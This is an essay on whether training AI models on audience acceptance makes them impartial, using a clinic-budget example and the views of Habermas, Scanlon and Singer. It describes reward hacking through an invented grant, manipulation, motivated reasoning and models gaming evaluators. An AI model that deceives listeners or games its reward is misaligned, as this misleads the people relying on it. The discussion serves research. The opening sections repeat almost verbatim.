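# Does training AI models to justify and persuade push them toward impartial values?

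## The question and the ideas behind it

Developers train many AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on whether an audience accepts what they write. The audience may be paid raters, members of the public or another AI model. Accepting may mean changing a belief, naming a winner in a debate or endorsing a statement. Philosophers have long argued that having to satisfy everyone affected pushes a speaker toward impartial reasons. Whether this training does the same to a model is a newer, largely empirical question.

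Suppose a town clinic can't afford everything its patients want next year. The director wants a plan for dividing the budget, with an explanation, so developers train a model to write one. They show its plans to listeners from several groups: parents of young children, pensioners with long-term illnesses, shift workers who need evening appointments, and a few people on dialysis. Each listener accepts or rejects the plan, and the model gets a higher reward when more of them accept.

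A fair plan can earn that reward. The parents lose a Saturday session, the dialysis patients keep their machine, and the explanation gives each group the real reason for its share. A plan that serves the two largest groups, the parents and pensioners, can also earn it, because they outnumber the dialysis patients, who lose the machine and object. A false account can earn it too. If the model writes that a regional grant will cover the shortfall and nobody needs to lose anything, the listeners like what they read and cannot check that there is no grant.

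The majority plan's reward depends on the aggregation rule, which combines many listeners' verdicts into one reward. The plan does well if the reward is the average over all listeners, but badly if it is the lowest group score, because the dialysis patients reject the plan. Neither rule penalizes the invented grant, which pleases all four groups.

### How a verdict changes a model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try things and scoring the results. It was developed around games, where the score comes from winning. Nobody can write down a formula for scoring how good an explanation is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, describes the usual solution. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high predicted scores while staying close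 to a reference model.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a widely used method in which the model writes several answers to the same request and the training program compares their rewards. Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the judge gives one point to each of the three it accepts and zero to the rest. The average is 0.375, so each accepted answer is 0.625 above average and each rejected answer is 0.375 below. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the accepted answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable, but no step examines why an answer scored well. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

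The judge is the person or model whose verdict supplies the reward. An AI judge is itself a language model. In the setup that *Grad2Reward* (2026) sets out, it receives the request, the answer and a written criterion, and returns "True" or "False". The reward is

r = w if the verdict is True, and 0 otherwise,

where w is the weight that the developers gave the criterion. For the clinic, a criterion might read "a shift worker would accept this plan". *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of models that operate computer interfaces, describes such judges as a tool for tasks too ambiguous for fixed rules, and counts keeping them reliable under prolonged training as an open problem.

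A judge can also report a degree of belief. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) uses historical criminal trials from London's Central Criminal Court. A model plays the prosecutor, and a simulated juror reports a probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. Some jurors start at 0.5, while stubborn ones start at 0.1. In the basic version, the reward depends only on how far that probability moves, not on whether the defendant was actually guilty. This is the simplest form of persuasion training, which rewards a model for moving a listener's belief or choice toward a set position.

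A model can learn its judge's mistakes. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used 814 training runs to teach small models to answer factual questions or abstain. When a judge wrongly rewarded a single answer, the model memorized it for that question alone. Errors about a whole kind of question spread much further. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the model it trained refused 98% of new questions about such capitals. Factual questions about capitals are very different from decisions about clinic budgets, but it seems plausible that a judge that consistently misjudged one kind of patient would pass on that error in the same way, and the model's average score might not reveal it.

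### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical pattern in which the training reward keeps climbing while the quality that users care about peaks and then declines. The model does get better at what the reward measures, rather than just memorizing the training examples, but the measure was never quite right. Lambert's examples include long, confident-sounding answers that score well without helping anyone, and answers that tell users what they want to hear. Lambert says the problem never fully goes away in training from human feedback, because the reward is itself a learned approximation.

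The invented grant is a clear case of reward hacking. The majority plan is harder to classify. If the director wanted a plan that most patients would accept, the model produced one. It counts as a hack only if the reward was meant to encourage fairness to everyone, so we need to know what such fairness would be.

### What impartiality asks for

In this report, impartiality means giving equal weight to the similar interests of everyone affected, whoever they are. The word also has a weaker sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) presents the philosopher Bernard Gert's analysis, on which a person is impartial in some respect toward a group if it makes no difference to the person's actions which members gain or lose. Deciding by coin toss is impartial in this sense, but a parent who tosses a coin over an heirloom already promised to one son still wrongs him, and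 a clinic that allocated its budget by lottery would be ignoring need.

Equal weight also doesn't mean equal shares. Dialysis may cost many times as much as an evening appointment, but the extra spending can be fair because staying alive and having a convenient appointment are not equivalent interests. "Everyone affected" also includes people who aren't in the room, such as patients too ill to attend and families who won't move to the town until spring. These people give no verdict that could count toward the reward.

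Two traditions in moral philosophy connect impartiality with giving reasons. In the version of contractualism that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* attributes to T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if principles no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. In the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's discourse ethics, a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in a free argument among equals.

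Both views concern what people *could* accept or reasonably reject, whereas a training reward records what particular listeners *did* accept, given the information they had. Even a speaker who sincerely aims at universal agreement may not have equal concern for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses David Hume's remark that anyone who calls a person vicious expects the whole audience to agree, and must therefore speak from a point of view common to all. The entry points out that an elitist might believe that the powerful deserve more and still expect every competent judge to agree.

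### Persuading and justifying

To persuade someone is to change their mind. To justify a plan to someone is to offer reasons meant to show that it is acceptable to them, and this succeeds only if the reasons are good. Either can happen without the other. A sound case for keeping the dialysis machine may fail to persuade a tired parent, while the invented grant persuades everybody without justifying anything.

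Theorists of argument have tried to close the gap by choosing a better audience. *Perelman's Universal Audience Between Norms and Facts* (2002) quotes Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, who call an argument persuasive if it claims validity only for a particular audience, and convincing if it presumes to win over every rational being. Nobody can assemble every rational being, so the speaker has to imagine them. Study notes at McMaster University on Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca's book record the objection that audiences sometimes accept bad arguments and reject ones they ought to accept, and that a speaker can be wrong about what a reasonable audience would think. If this objection is right, an audience's acceptance is only evidence that a reason is good.

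Persuasion can use honest or dishonest methods. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the listener free to weigh them, from manipulation, which bypasses the listener's capacity to reason. Manipulation influences people by deceiving, pressuring or exploiting them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction and acknowledges that it is difficult to apply.

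The difference bears directly on what a reward can measure. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind counted how often a model used manipulative cues, and separately measured how far participants changed their beliefs or behavior. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict success. A reward for changed minds therefore need not favor manipulation in every setting, and a high score is no sign that a model avoided it. (The researchers steered this model with written instructions; they did not train it on the participants' reactions, which might well change the picture.)

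### Statements, reasoning and values

A claim that training made a model impartial could be about the model's statements to an audience, the reasoning behind them, or the values that guide it when it has no audience. Evidence that one of these is impartial is often weak evidence that the others are.

Statements are the easiest to check. We can check the factual claims against the clinic's books and read the plan to see whether it gives similar interests similar weight. Another test keeps the patients and their needs fixed and changes only who is listening. If the model includes the dialysis machine in the plan only when dialysis patients are in the room, it was serving its listeners.

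Reasoning is harder to assess. Many models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In the clinic case, an observer would check whether the model compares needs and then arrives at a plan, or starts with the plan most likely to pass and then collects arguments for it. The second is motivated reasoning, which means arguing for a conclusion one already favors. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) suggests how such reasoning might be scored. It uses an AI judge to read a model's working on coding tasks and rate from 0 to 5 the extent to which the model predicts what its evaluator will accept. The judge separately rates whether the model identifies a way to exploit the evaluator.

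In the clinic, however, a high rating for predicting the listener would not settle the matter, because an impartial planner also asks what the dialysis patients would object to. It matters whether the model counts their objection because of what they stand to lose or because their refusal would lower its reward. Written working can also leave out whatever produced the answer. A better test would change one fact about need and, separately, one fact about the listeners' tastes, and see which change alters the plan.

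I use "values" to mean the priorities that guide a model's choices across situations, including those where nobody will judge what it chooses. I am not making a claim about feelings.

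## The question and the ideas behind it

Developers train many AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on whether an audience accepts what they write. The audience may be paid raters, members of the public or another AI model. Accepting may mean changing a belief, naming the winner of a debate or endorsing a statement. Philosophers have long argued that having to satisfy everyone affected pushes a speaker toward impartial reasons. Whether this training does the same to a model is a newer, largely empirical question.

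Suppose a town clinic cannot afford everything its patients want next year, and its director wants a plan for dividing the budget, with an explanation. Developers train a model for the job by showing its plans to listeners from several groups: parents of young children, pensioners with long-term illnesses, shift workers who need evening appointments, and a handful of people on dialysis. Each listener accepts or rejects the plan, and the model's reward rises as more of them accept.

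A fair plan can earn that reward. In this plan, the parents lose a Saturday session, the dialysis patients keep their machine, and the explanation gives each group the real reason for its share. A plan that takes the machine from the dialysis patients to serve the parents and pensioners can also earn it, because those are the two largest groups and their approval outnumbers the patients' objections. The model can also earn it with a false claim that a regional grant will cover the shortfall and nobody need lose anything, because the listeners like the claim and cannot check it.

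The majority plan's reward depends on the aggregation rule, which turns many listeners' verdicts into one reward. An average over all listeners favors the plan. If the lowest group score sets the reward, the plan earns a low one because the dialysis patients reject it. Neither rule penalizes the invented grant, which pleases all four groups.

### How a verdict changes a model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts. In a game, the score comes from winning, but nobody can write down a formula for scoring how good an explanation is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, describes the usual solution. People compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce answers with high predicted scores while staying close to a reference model.

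*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a common training method in which the model writes several answers to the same request and the training program compares their rewards. Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the judge gives one point to each of the three it accepts and zero to the rest. The average reward is 0.375, so each accepted answer is 0.625 above average and each rejected answer is 0.375 below. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the accepted answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. The procedure does not examine why an answer scored well.

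The judge is the person or model whose verdict supplies the reward. An AI judge is itself a language model. In the setup that *Grad2Reward* (2026) sets out, it receives the request, the answer and a written criterion, and returns "True" or "False". The reward is

r = w if the verdict is True, and 0 otherwise,

where w is the weight that the developers gave the criterion. For the clinic, a criterion might read "a shift worker would accept this plan". *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of models that operate computer interfaces, describes such judges as a tool for tasks too ambiguous for fixed rules, and counts keeping them reliable under prolonged training as an open problem.

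A judge can also report a degree of belief. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) uses historical criminal trials from London's Central Criminal Court. A model plays the prosecutor, and a simulated juror reports a probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. Some jurors start at 0.5, while stubborn ones start at 0.1. In the basic version, the reward depends only on how far that probability moves, regardless of whether the defendant is guilty. This is the simplest form of persuasion training, which rewards a model for moving a listener's belief or choice toward a set position.

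A judge's mistakes can pass to the model, though not all of them spread. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 training runs to teach small models to answer factual questions or abstain. When a judge wrongly rewarded a single answer, the model memorized it for that question alone. Errors about a whole kind of question spread much further. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the model it trained then refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals. Questions about capitals are quite different from decisions about clinic budgets, but it seems plausible that a judge with a consistent blind spot about one kind of patient would pass it on in the same way, and the overall scores might not reveal it.

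### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the designers meant it to encourage. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the training reward typically keeps climbing while the quality that users care about peaks and then declines. The model does get better at what the reward measures, rather than just memorizing the training examples, but the measure was faulty from the start. Lambert's examples include giving long, confident-sounding answers that score well without helping anyone, and telling users what they want to hear. According to Lambert, the problem never fully goes away in training from human feedback, because the reward is itself a learned approximation.

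The invented grant is a clear case of reward hacking. The majority plan is harder to classify. If the director wanted a plan that most patients would accept, the model produced one. The plan counts as a hack only if the developers meant the reward to encourage fairness to everyone, and that requires some account of what fairness to everyone is.

### What impartiality asks for

Impartiality here means giving equal weight to the comparable interests of everyone affected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) presents a thinner notion from the philosopher Bernard Gert, in which a person is impartial in some respect toward a group if it makes no difference to their actions which members gain or lose. A coin toss meets this definition, but a parent who tosses a coin to decide who gets an heirloom already promised to one son wrongs that son, and a clinic that allocated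 its budget by lottery would be ignoring need.

Equal weight does not mean equal shares either. Dialysis may cost many times more than an evening appointment, and spending more on it can be fair because staying alive is a greater interest than having a convenient appointment time. "Everyone affected" also includes people who are not in the room, such as patients too ill to attend and families who won't move to the town until spring. None of them can give a verdict that would count toward the reward.

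Two traditions in moral philosophy tie impartiality to giving reasons. According to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by principles no one could reasonably reject. According to Jürgen Habermas's discourse ethics, a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in free and equal argument.

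Both views concern what people could accept or reasonably reject, whereas a training reward records what particular listeners actually accepted, given the information they had. Even a speaker who sincerely aims at universal agreement may not have equal concern for everyone. David Hume remarked that anyone who calls a person vicious expects the whole audience to agree, and must therefore speak from a point of view common to all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this remark and points out that an elitist might believe the powerful deserve more and expect everyone who judges correctly to agree.

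### Persuading and justifying

Persuading someone means changing their mind, while justifying a plan to someone means offering reasons meant to show that it is acceptable to them. A justification succeeds only if the reasons are good. Either can succeed without the other. A tired parent may be unmoved by a sound case for keeping the dialysis machine, while the invented grant persuades everyone but does not justify the plan.

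Theorists of argument have tried to close the gap by choosing a better audience. *Perelman's Universal Audience Between Norms and Facts* (2002) quotes Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, who call an argument persuasive if it claims validity only for a particular audience, and convincing if it presumes to win over every rational being. Speakers have to imagine this second audience because they can't assemble it. Study notes on their book at McMaster University record the objection that audiences sometimes accept bad arguments and reject ones they ought to accept, and that a speaker can be wrong about what a reasonable audience would think. If that is right, an audience's acceptance is at best evidence that a reason is good.

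Persuasion can be honest or dishonest. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the listener free to weigh them. Manipulation gets around the listener's capacity to reason by deceiving, pressuring or exploiting them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws much the same distinction and acknowledges that it is hard to apply.

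The difference bears directly on what a reward can measure. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues counted how often a model used manipulative cues, and separately measured how far participants changed their beliefs or behavior. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict success. A reward for changed minds therefore need not favor manipulation in every setting, and a high score is no sign that a model avoided it. (The researchers steered this model with written instructions. They did not train it on the participants' reactions, which might well change the picture.)

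### Statements, reasoning and values

A claim that training made a model impartial could be about the model's statements to an audience, the reasoning behind them, or the values that guide the model when it has no audience. Evidence that one of these is impartial is often weak evidence that the others are.

Statements are the easiest to check. We can compare the factual claims with the clinic's books and see whether the plan gives similar interests similar weight. Another useful test is to change only who is listening, while keeping the patients and their needs the same. If the model includes the dialysis machine only when the dialysis patients are listening, it is favoring its listeners.

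Reasoning is harder to assess. Many models write out their working before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. In the clinic case, an observer would check whether the working compares needs and then arrives at a plan, or starts with the plan most likely to pass and then collects arguments for it. The second is motivated reasoning, which means arguing toward a conclusion one already favors. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) suggests a way to score this. It uses an AI judge to read a model's working on coding tasks and rate from 0 to 5 how far the model predicts what its evaluator will accept. The judge separately rates whether the model identifies a way to exploit the evaluator.

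In the clinic, a high rating for predicting the listener would not show whether the planner is impartial, because an impartial planner also asks what the dialysis patients would object to. The difference is whether it counts their objection because of what they stand to lose or because their refusal would reduce its reward. Its written reasoning can also leave out whatever produced the answer. A better test would be to change one fact about need and, separately, one fact about the listeners' tastes, and see which changes the plan.

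"Values" here means the priorities that steer a model's choices across situations, including those where nobody will judge the choice, whether or not the model has feelings. People can want to justify themselves to others as a way of getting cooperation or for its own sake, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this difference to separate contractualism from theories of morality built on self-interest. Both motives may produce the same speech in front of an audience. Habermas drew a related distinction between strategic action, which aims at success, and communicative action, which aims at agreement based on reasons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains, a strategic speaker can use language quite normally and leave listeners wrongly believing that the aim is mutual understanding.

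The telling test is therefore to let the model move the clinic's money between accounts itself, with nobody to read an explanation and no reward to follow, and see whether the dialysis patients fare as well as they did in the public plan. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) applies a similar principle to models that are being persuaded. Since a stated stance need not reflect a real change of belief, the study examines how persuaded agents carry out later tasks such as web research. It found shifts that varied with the task and the measure and were not always statistically significant. Because the study covers models as listeners, mainly its method applies to the clinic.

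### The two predictions

Training a model to justify and persuade might make it more impartial because reasons that favor one group tend not to persuade others. An argument that parents matter more will win no votes from people on dialysis, and a single plan that everyone reads cannot promise the same evening slot to each group. As the audience grows more varied, appeals to one group's advantage lose support elsewhere, and the reasons that remain persuasive are those anyone could accept. It might also be easier for a model to learn one general habit of fair reasoning than to learn the weaknesses of every audience. On this view, wider and better-informed audiences should make both the model's statements and its reasoning more impartial, and the habit should persist when there is no audience.

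According to the rival view, training rewards acceptance and so strengthens whatever produces it. Inventing a grant is easier than finding a compromise, flattery requires no concession from the clinic, and pressure works on people who want to go home. A varied audience rules out some of these tricks, but the ones that please everybody still work. On this account, the model learns to understand its listeners well. If so, false claims and pressure should increase along with acceptance wherever listeners cannot detect them, and any fairness toward the dialysis patients should fade once their verdict no longer counts.

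Both sides can accept that a model's public statements may become fairer when listeners can catch unfair ones. They disagree about what happens when listeners cannot check, and about whether any gain in fairness extends to the model's reasoning and values.

Several kinds of evidence bear on that dispute. Philosophers have argued over whether giving reasons to others commits a speaker to impartiality. Theorists have used formal models to work out what a speaker who cares only about success would tell a given audience, and psychologists have run experiments on people who must justify or persuade. The most direct evidence comes from training experiments, in which researchers reward AI models for changing minds, winning debates, gaining approval from groups that disagree, or giving good reasons. Other studies record how moral judgments change when AI models deliberate together. Deployed systems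 add evidence from ordinary use, where listeners have their own purposes and the conversations aren't designed as tests.

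## Philosophical arguments that justification requires impartiality

The philosophers Jürgen Habermas, T. M. Scanlon and Peter Singer each argued, in different ways, that anyone who seriously offers reasons to other people is committed to reasons that treat everyone alike. They were writing about human beings, and about what makes a justification good. The hopeful prediction that training will make AI models impartial needs a further step, from "a valid justification must be impartial" to "a speaker rewarded when people accept its justifications will become impartial", and most of the difficulty is in that step.

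### What people assume when they argue

Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, starts from the problem that people in a modern society no longer share a religion or an idea of the good life, yet still argue about right and wrong as if argument could settle the matter. He suggests that they do still share the practice of arguing, and he tries to derive a moral principle from it.

1. A norm can claim to be valid only if everyone it concerns could accept it in a practical discourse, meaning a discussion of what people ought to do.
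2. People who argue in earnest have to assume that nobody with something relevant to contribute is shut out, that everyone has an equal chance to contribute, that participants mean what they say, and that no pressure affects their answers, so that only the better reasons produce a yes or a no.
3. If everyone takes part on equal terms, only reasons that give equal weight to everybody's interests and values can affect the outcome. If nobody lies or threatens, nothing except reasons can tip the balance.
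4. A norm is therefore valid when all concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, the foreseeable consequences and side effects that its general observance would have for each person's interests and value-orientations.

The last line is Habermas's principle of universalization, which he labels (U). Habermas uses "accept" to mean agreement based on reasons, and he explicitly rules out a contract that each party signs for private advantage. The clinic's majority plan fails (U) because the dialysis patients could not accept losing their machine. The plan with the invented grant also fails, even though everyone in the room agrees to it, because their agreement depends on a lie.

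Habermas defends the second premise by arguing that anyone who denies it commits a performative contradiction, meaning that what they assert conflicts with what they must assume in order to assert it. The stock example is "I do not exist." In an earlier essay, Habermas considered someone who claims to have *convinced* a listener by lying. The claim undermines itself because convincing people requires reasons, and the liar has at most talked the listener into something. A group that silences some of its members and then claims to have convinced itself undermines its own claim in the same way. So does a skeptic who argues against the four assumptions, since the skeptic relies on them while arguing.

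This applies to people who claim to be arguing in good faith, but much less to a speaker who only wants to win. Someone who invents a grant is pretending to follow the rules of argument, and the pretense isn't contradictory as long as the speaker is honest about it in private.

The third premise is also open to doubt. Critics say that the argument is circular because the second premise already contains moral equality. Habermas replies that the assumptions are rules for arguing and have no moral content. Open access to a discussion, for example, does not imply that any norm binds everyone. This reply may answer the charge of circularity, but it makes the third premise harder to defend. A clinic committee could let dialysis patients speak for as long as anybody else and then give their lives little weight. The patients' power to refuse would prevent this, but the same power would let a stubborn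 parent hold out for more than a fair share. Habermas can exclude the stubborn parent by insisting that only good reasons count, but then impartiality seems to have been part of the meaning of "good reasons" from the start.

### What no one could reasonably reject

Scanlon focuses on the right to refuse and asks which refusals are reasonable. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he adds two conditions to the test described earlier. The principles must be ones no one could reasonably reject as a basis for *informed* and *unforced* general agreement.

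To apply the test, we compare how a principle would burden a person in each position it affects with how the alternatives would burden other people. Someone can reasonably reject the principle if their objection to it is stronger than the objections that others would have to some alternative. Suppose the clinic's principle is that money goes wherever most patients want it. A dialysis patient objects that this would be fatal. Under a different principle, the strongest objection might come from a parent who loses a Saturday session. The patient's objection is stronger, so the majority principle fails. The parent can vote against the alternative, but voting against it doesn't show that it is reasonable to reject it.

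The test is impartial because it compares positions regardless of who occupies them. It also weighs each objection by its own strength, however few people share it.

In an earlier essay, *Contractualism and Utilitarianism* (1982), Scanlon explained why anyone would care about passing the test: moral motivation comes from a desire to be able to justify one's actions to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject. Being believed does not satisfy this desire. If the clinic's director won every patient's approval with the invented grant, the director would still know that the plan was unjustified. In training, the same deception would earn the full reward if the reward were based on approval alone.

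Scanlon thought the desire to be able to justify one's actions to others was common and quite strong, but easily deflected by self-interest and self-deception. People go to great lengths to avoid admitting that they cannot justify what they do, sometimes by finding a justification that sounds good enough. His test also assumes that everyone applying it already wants principles that others with the same aim could accept. They can use it to work out what that desire commits them to, but it is no evidence that practice at persuading people would create the desire.

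### From the group to everyone

*The Expanding Circle* (Singer, 1981) comes closest to describing something like a training process. It presents a speculative history of ethics, set among early humans in a small group. Animals can growl at one stranger and welcome another without defending the difference, but once people can talk, others can ask them why they did something.

In Singer's example, a woman takes nuts that someone else gathered but forbids anyone to take hers. When the others ask her to justify the difference, she can't just say that it benefits her, because the group wants a reason that all its members can accept. She might reply that the best warriors deserve more nuts. That reason applies to everybody, so it will count against her if her own skills decline. Singer admits that she may give this reason only because she is a good warrior herself. But she still has to give her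 case at least "an impartial guise", and Singer thinks that even this gives ethical reasoning a place to start.

Singer then has to show that giving disinterested reasons requires giving equal weight to everyone's interests. Many disinterested principles, such as "everyone should look after themselves" and "never lie, whatever happens", give no weight to other people's welfare. Singer asks what could support such a principle. If its supporters say that following it is good for everybody, they are already relying on equal concern for everybody. If they simply like the principle, their liking is one preference among many, with no special authority. They might instead call it a moral truth that holds whatever anyone wants, but Singer replied in 1981 that nobody had explained what such a truth would be or why it would give us a reason to act. He concluded that equal consideration of interests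 was the only rational basis left.

The last stage extends this beyond the group, and Singer raises an objection to it. A group that demands public justification need not demand anything on behalf of outsiders, and may even resist arguments that count outsiders equally, since its members often do better by ignoring outsiders. He quotes a passage from Leviticus that allows the Israelites to buy slaves from surrounding nations but forbids them to enslave one another. An Israelite could recommend that code disinterestedly to any other Israelite, but could hardly recommend it that way to a Canaanite.

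Singer answers that reasoning is like an escalator, which people may step onto without knowing how far it will take them. Someone who accepts that "it benefits me" is not a justification will have trouble explaining why "it benefits my society" is one. The same problem arises for "it benefits humanity", and Singer thinks there is no good reason to stop before including every being that can feel pleasure or pain.

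Singer offers some history in support. In parts of Europe, the law once prevented foreigners from inheriting property. France's revolutionary assembly abolished its version in 1790 in the name of human brotherhood. The Napoleonic Code soon restored the rule for foreigners whose own countries did not let French citizens inherit, and France dropped that restriction in 1819. This history fits Singer's escalator, but also other explanations. Singer notes that Edward Westermarck attributed the widening of moral concern to growing communities and wider sympathies, and accepts that these and reasoning probably all played a part.

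In an afterword to the 2011 edition, Singer withdrew an important part of the argument. Each person's interests are one set among many, but the claim that they matter no more than anyone else's is a value judgment. Singer could not treat this judgment as the default while denying that value judgments are ever true. He also acknowledged that someone might think it always wrong to push a stranger to his death to save several other people, even if they were one of the people who would otherwise die. Such a person claims no special privilege but still refuses to do what satisfies the most preferences. Singer turned instead to the possibility that there are objective moral truths, such as the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick's axiom that each person must regard anyone else's good as much as their own. On this later view, the demand to justify oneself to a group leads to equal concern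 only when combined with a separate moral premise.

### From valid reasons to rewarded ones

Even if all three arguments succeeded, they would not be enough to predict that training AI models to justify and persuade pushes them toward impartial values. Listeners would have to accept mainly valid justifications. Training on their acceptance would have to teach the model to look for validity rather than something that usually accompanies it. What the model learned would also have to carry over to choices that no listener sees.

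The first of these can easily fail. If the judge only accepts or rejects answers, the training method described earlier reinforces all accepted answers equally. A plan that relies on the invented grant is then reinforced as much as a fair one whenever it fools the judge.

Defenders can reply that developers can approximate an ideal audience. On Habermas's account, anyone who claims that a statement is true is obliged to defend it against all *future* objections. The claim about the invented grant might go unchallenged at one meeting, but next year's accounts would show that it was false. Developers could give listeners the clinic's books and enough time to read them, and let an opponent question the model. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher, is trained to write statements that people who disagree with each other will endorse.

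This is a good reply, and it supports the hopeful prediction about better-informed audiences. But if fairness depends on those conditions, we have no reason to expect it from training on hurried listeners who cannot check what they are told, and many real audiences are like that. Better conditions also help only with faults that listeners can find.

### Whether a rule of argument supplies a motive

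A speaker might know exactly what an impartial argument requires and still not act on it. Habermas concedes that there is "no direct route" from a consensus reached in discussion to action, and that moral insight has only the weak force of reasons. By his account, the rules of argument do not directly motivate anyone outside the discussion.

Singer describes a consistent hypocrite, someone who pursues self-interest in private and uses ethical reasoning in public to impress people. Such a person makes no logical error, but Singer thinks most people will not live this way, because inconsistency makes them uncomfortable and pretending in front of friends is a strain. He also observes that tools can change the purposes of the people who use them. People built cars to get from one place to another, and then began going for Sunday drives for pleasure. In the same way, people may begin to reason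 impartially to justify themselves, and then find they prefer to act on their conclusions.

Singer does not exaggerate how often this happens. In Britain, where donors were unpaid and never met the patients they helped, 94% of people did not give blood, though many of them were presumably as good at reasoning as the 6% who did.

It is not clear how much of this applies to a language model. A model meets each listener only once during training, so the strain of deceiving one's friends has no obvious counterpart. The comparison with cars is more promising. Training changes the same internal numbers that the model uses for everything else, so a model that wins acceptance by actually comparing patients' needs might keep comparing them when nobody is listening. A model also gains nothing from how the nuts or the clinic's budget are divided, which removes one ordinary source of human bias.

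A model trained to justify and persuade is rewarded for winning its listeners' approval, so motivated reasoning would earn as much reward as impartial reasoning if listeners could not tell them apart. The political theorist Jon Elster has argued that even self-interested speakers have good reasons to sound impartial. His argument supports the prediction that trained models will sound impartial, but leaves open whether they will have impartial values.

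### Those who cannot answer back

People affected by a decision can at least object if they are present when it is discussed, but animals cannot object, future people do not exist yet, and outsiders may never learn that the discussion took place. Habermas's first assumption covers anyone capable of speech and action who could make a relevant contribution, so animals can be discussed but cannot take part.

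If a plan holds back a tenth of the clinic's budget for the families who will move to the town in spring, everyone in the room gets a little less than they otherwise would, a few more of them reject the plan, and the reward falls. Training on acceptance would therefore push the model away from including those families. Singer feared that a tribe's demand for justification might have the same effect.

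The best philosophical reply is Singer's appeal to consistency. A model that has learned to reject "because it benefits us" as a reason within the group might also reject it when it is used to favor the group as a whole, since models often generalize beyond their training examples. But people who follow this reasoning only have to resist temptation, whereas the model would lose reward each time its concern for outsiders worked against its listeners' interests. The effect seems more likely to survive where concern for outsiders does little harm to those interests.

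Contractualists have another reply. Scanlon considers the possibility that a trustee could speak for a being that cannot speak for itself, so that we would ask what the trustee could reasonably reject. Developers could similarly add an AI judge instructed to represent the spring families, or the animals affected by a farming policy, so that plans that ignored them would lose reward. This might well work, but the developers would have to decide who gets a trustee, what the trustee should want and how much its verdict counts. They would then be putting the impartiality into the reward themselves. The resulting model might be fair to absent parties, but it would be weak evidence that having to persuade people makes a speaker fair.

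### More than one kind of impartiality

Informed and sincere people may still disagree after they have heard every argument, as Habermas expects. He separates questions about what is in everyone's equal interest from questions about how to live well, and applies (U) only to the former. Scanlon's approach also allows that several different principles might each pass the test. A defender can fairly say that impartiality narrows the options even if it leaves more than one.

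Training complicates this answer because a model can raise its acceptance rate even when disagreement persists, either by being vague or by offering each side enough to stop them from objecting. Habermas would call the latter a compromise, not agreement based on shared reasons, but a judge that returns only "accept" or "reject" cannot record the difference.

People who agree that everyone counts equally also disagree about what follows. Utilitarians, in the simplest version of their view, add up everyone's welfare and choose the action with the highest total. Scanlon compares objections one person at a time. In his best-known example, a man called Jones is trapped by fallen equipment in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving very painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. With enough viewers, their small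 disappointments could add up to more than his pain. Scanlon thinks we should free Jones immediately, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has an objection nearly as strong as his.

Invented numbers for the clinic can illustrate the disagreement. Each plan below leaves all three patients better off than they would be with no agreement, and the table shows how much each patient gains.

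| Plan | Parent | Shift worker | Dialysis patient | Total | Product | Lowest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 100 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 144 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |

Plan A has the highest total, plan B has the highest product (the three gains multiplied together), and plan C does the most for whoever gains least. If two patients swapped places, none of the figures in the last three columns would change, so every one of these rules is impartial in the sense that it does not matter *who* gains. They still recommend different plans. Someone who reports that training gave a model "impartial values" should therefore explain which rule its choices follow. (Scanlon's test is not quite any of them, since it weighs reasons and has no formula.)

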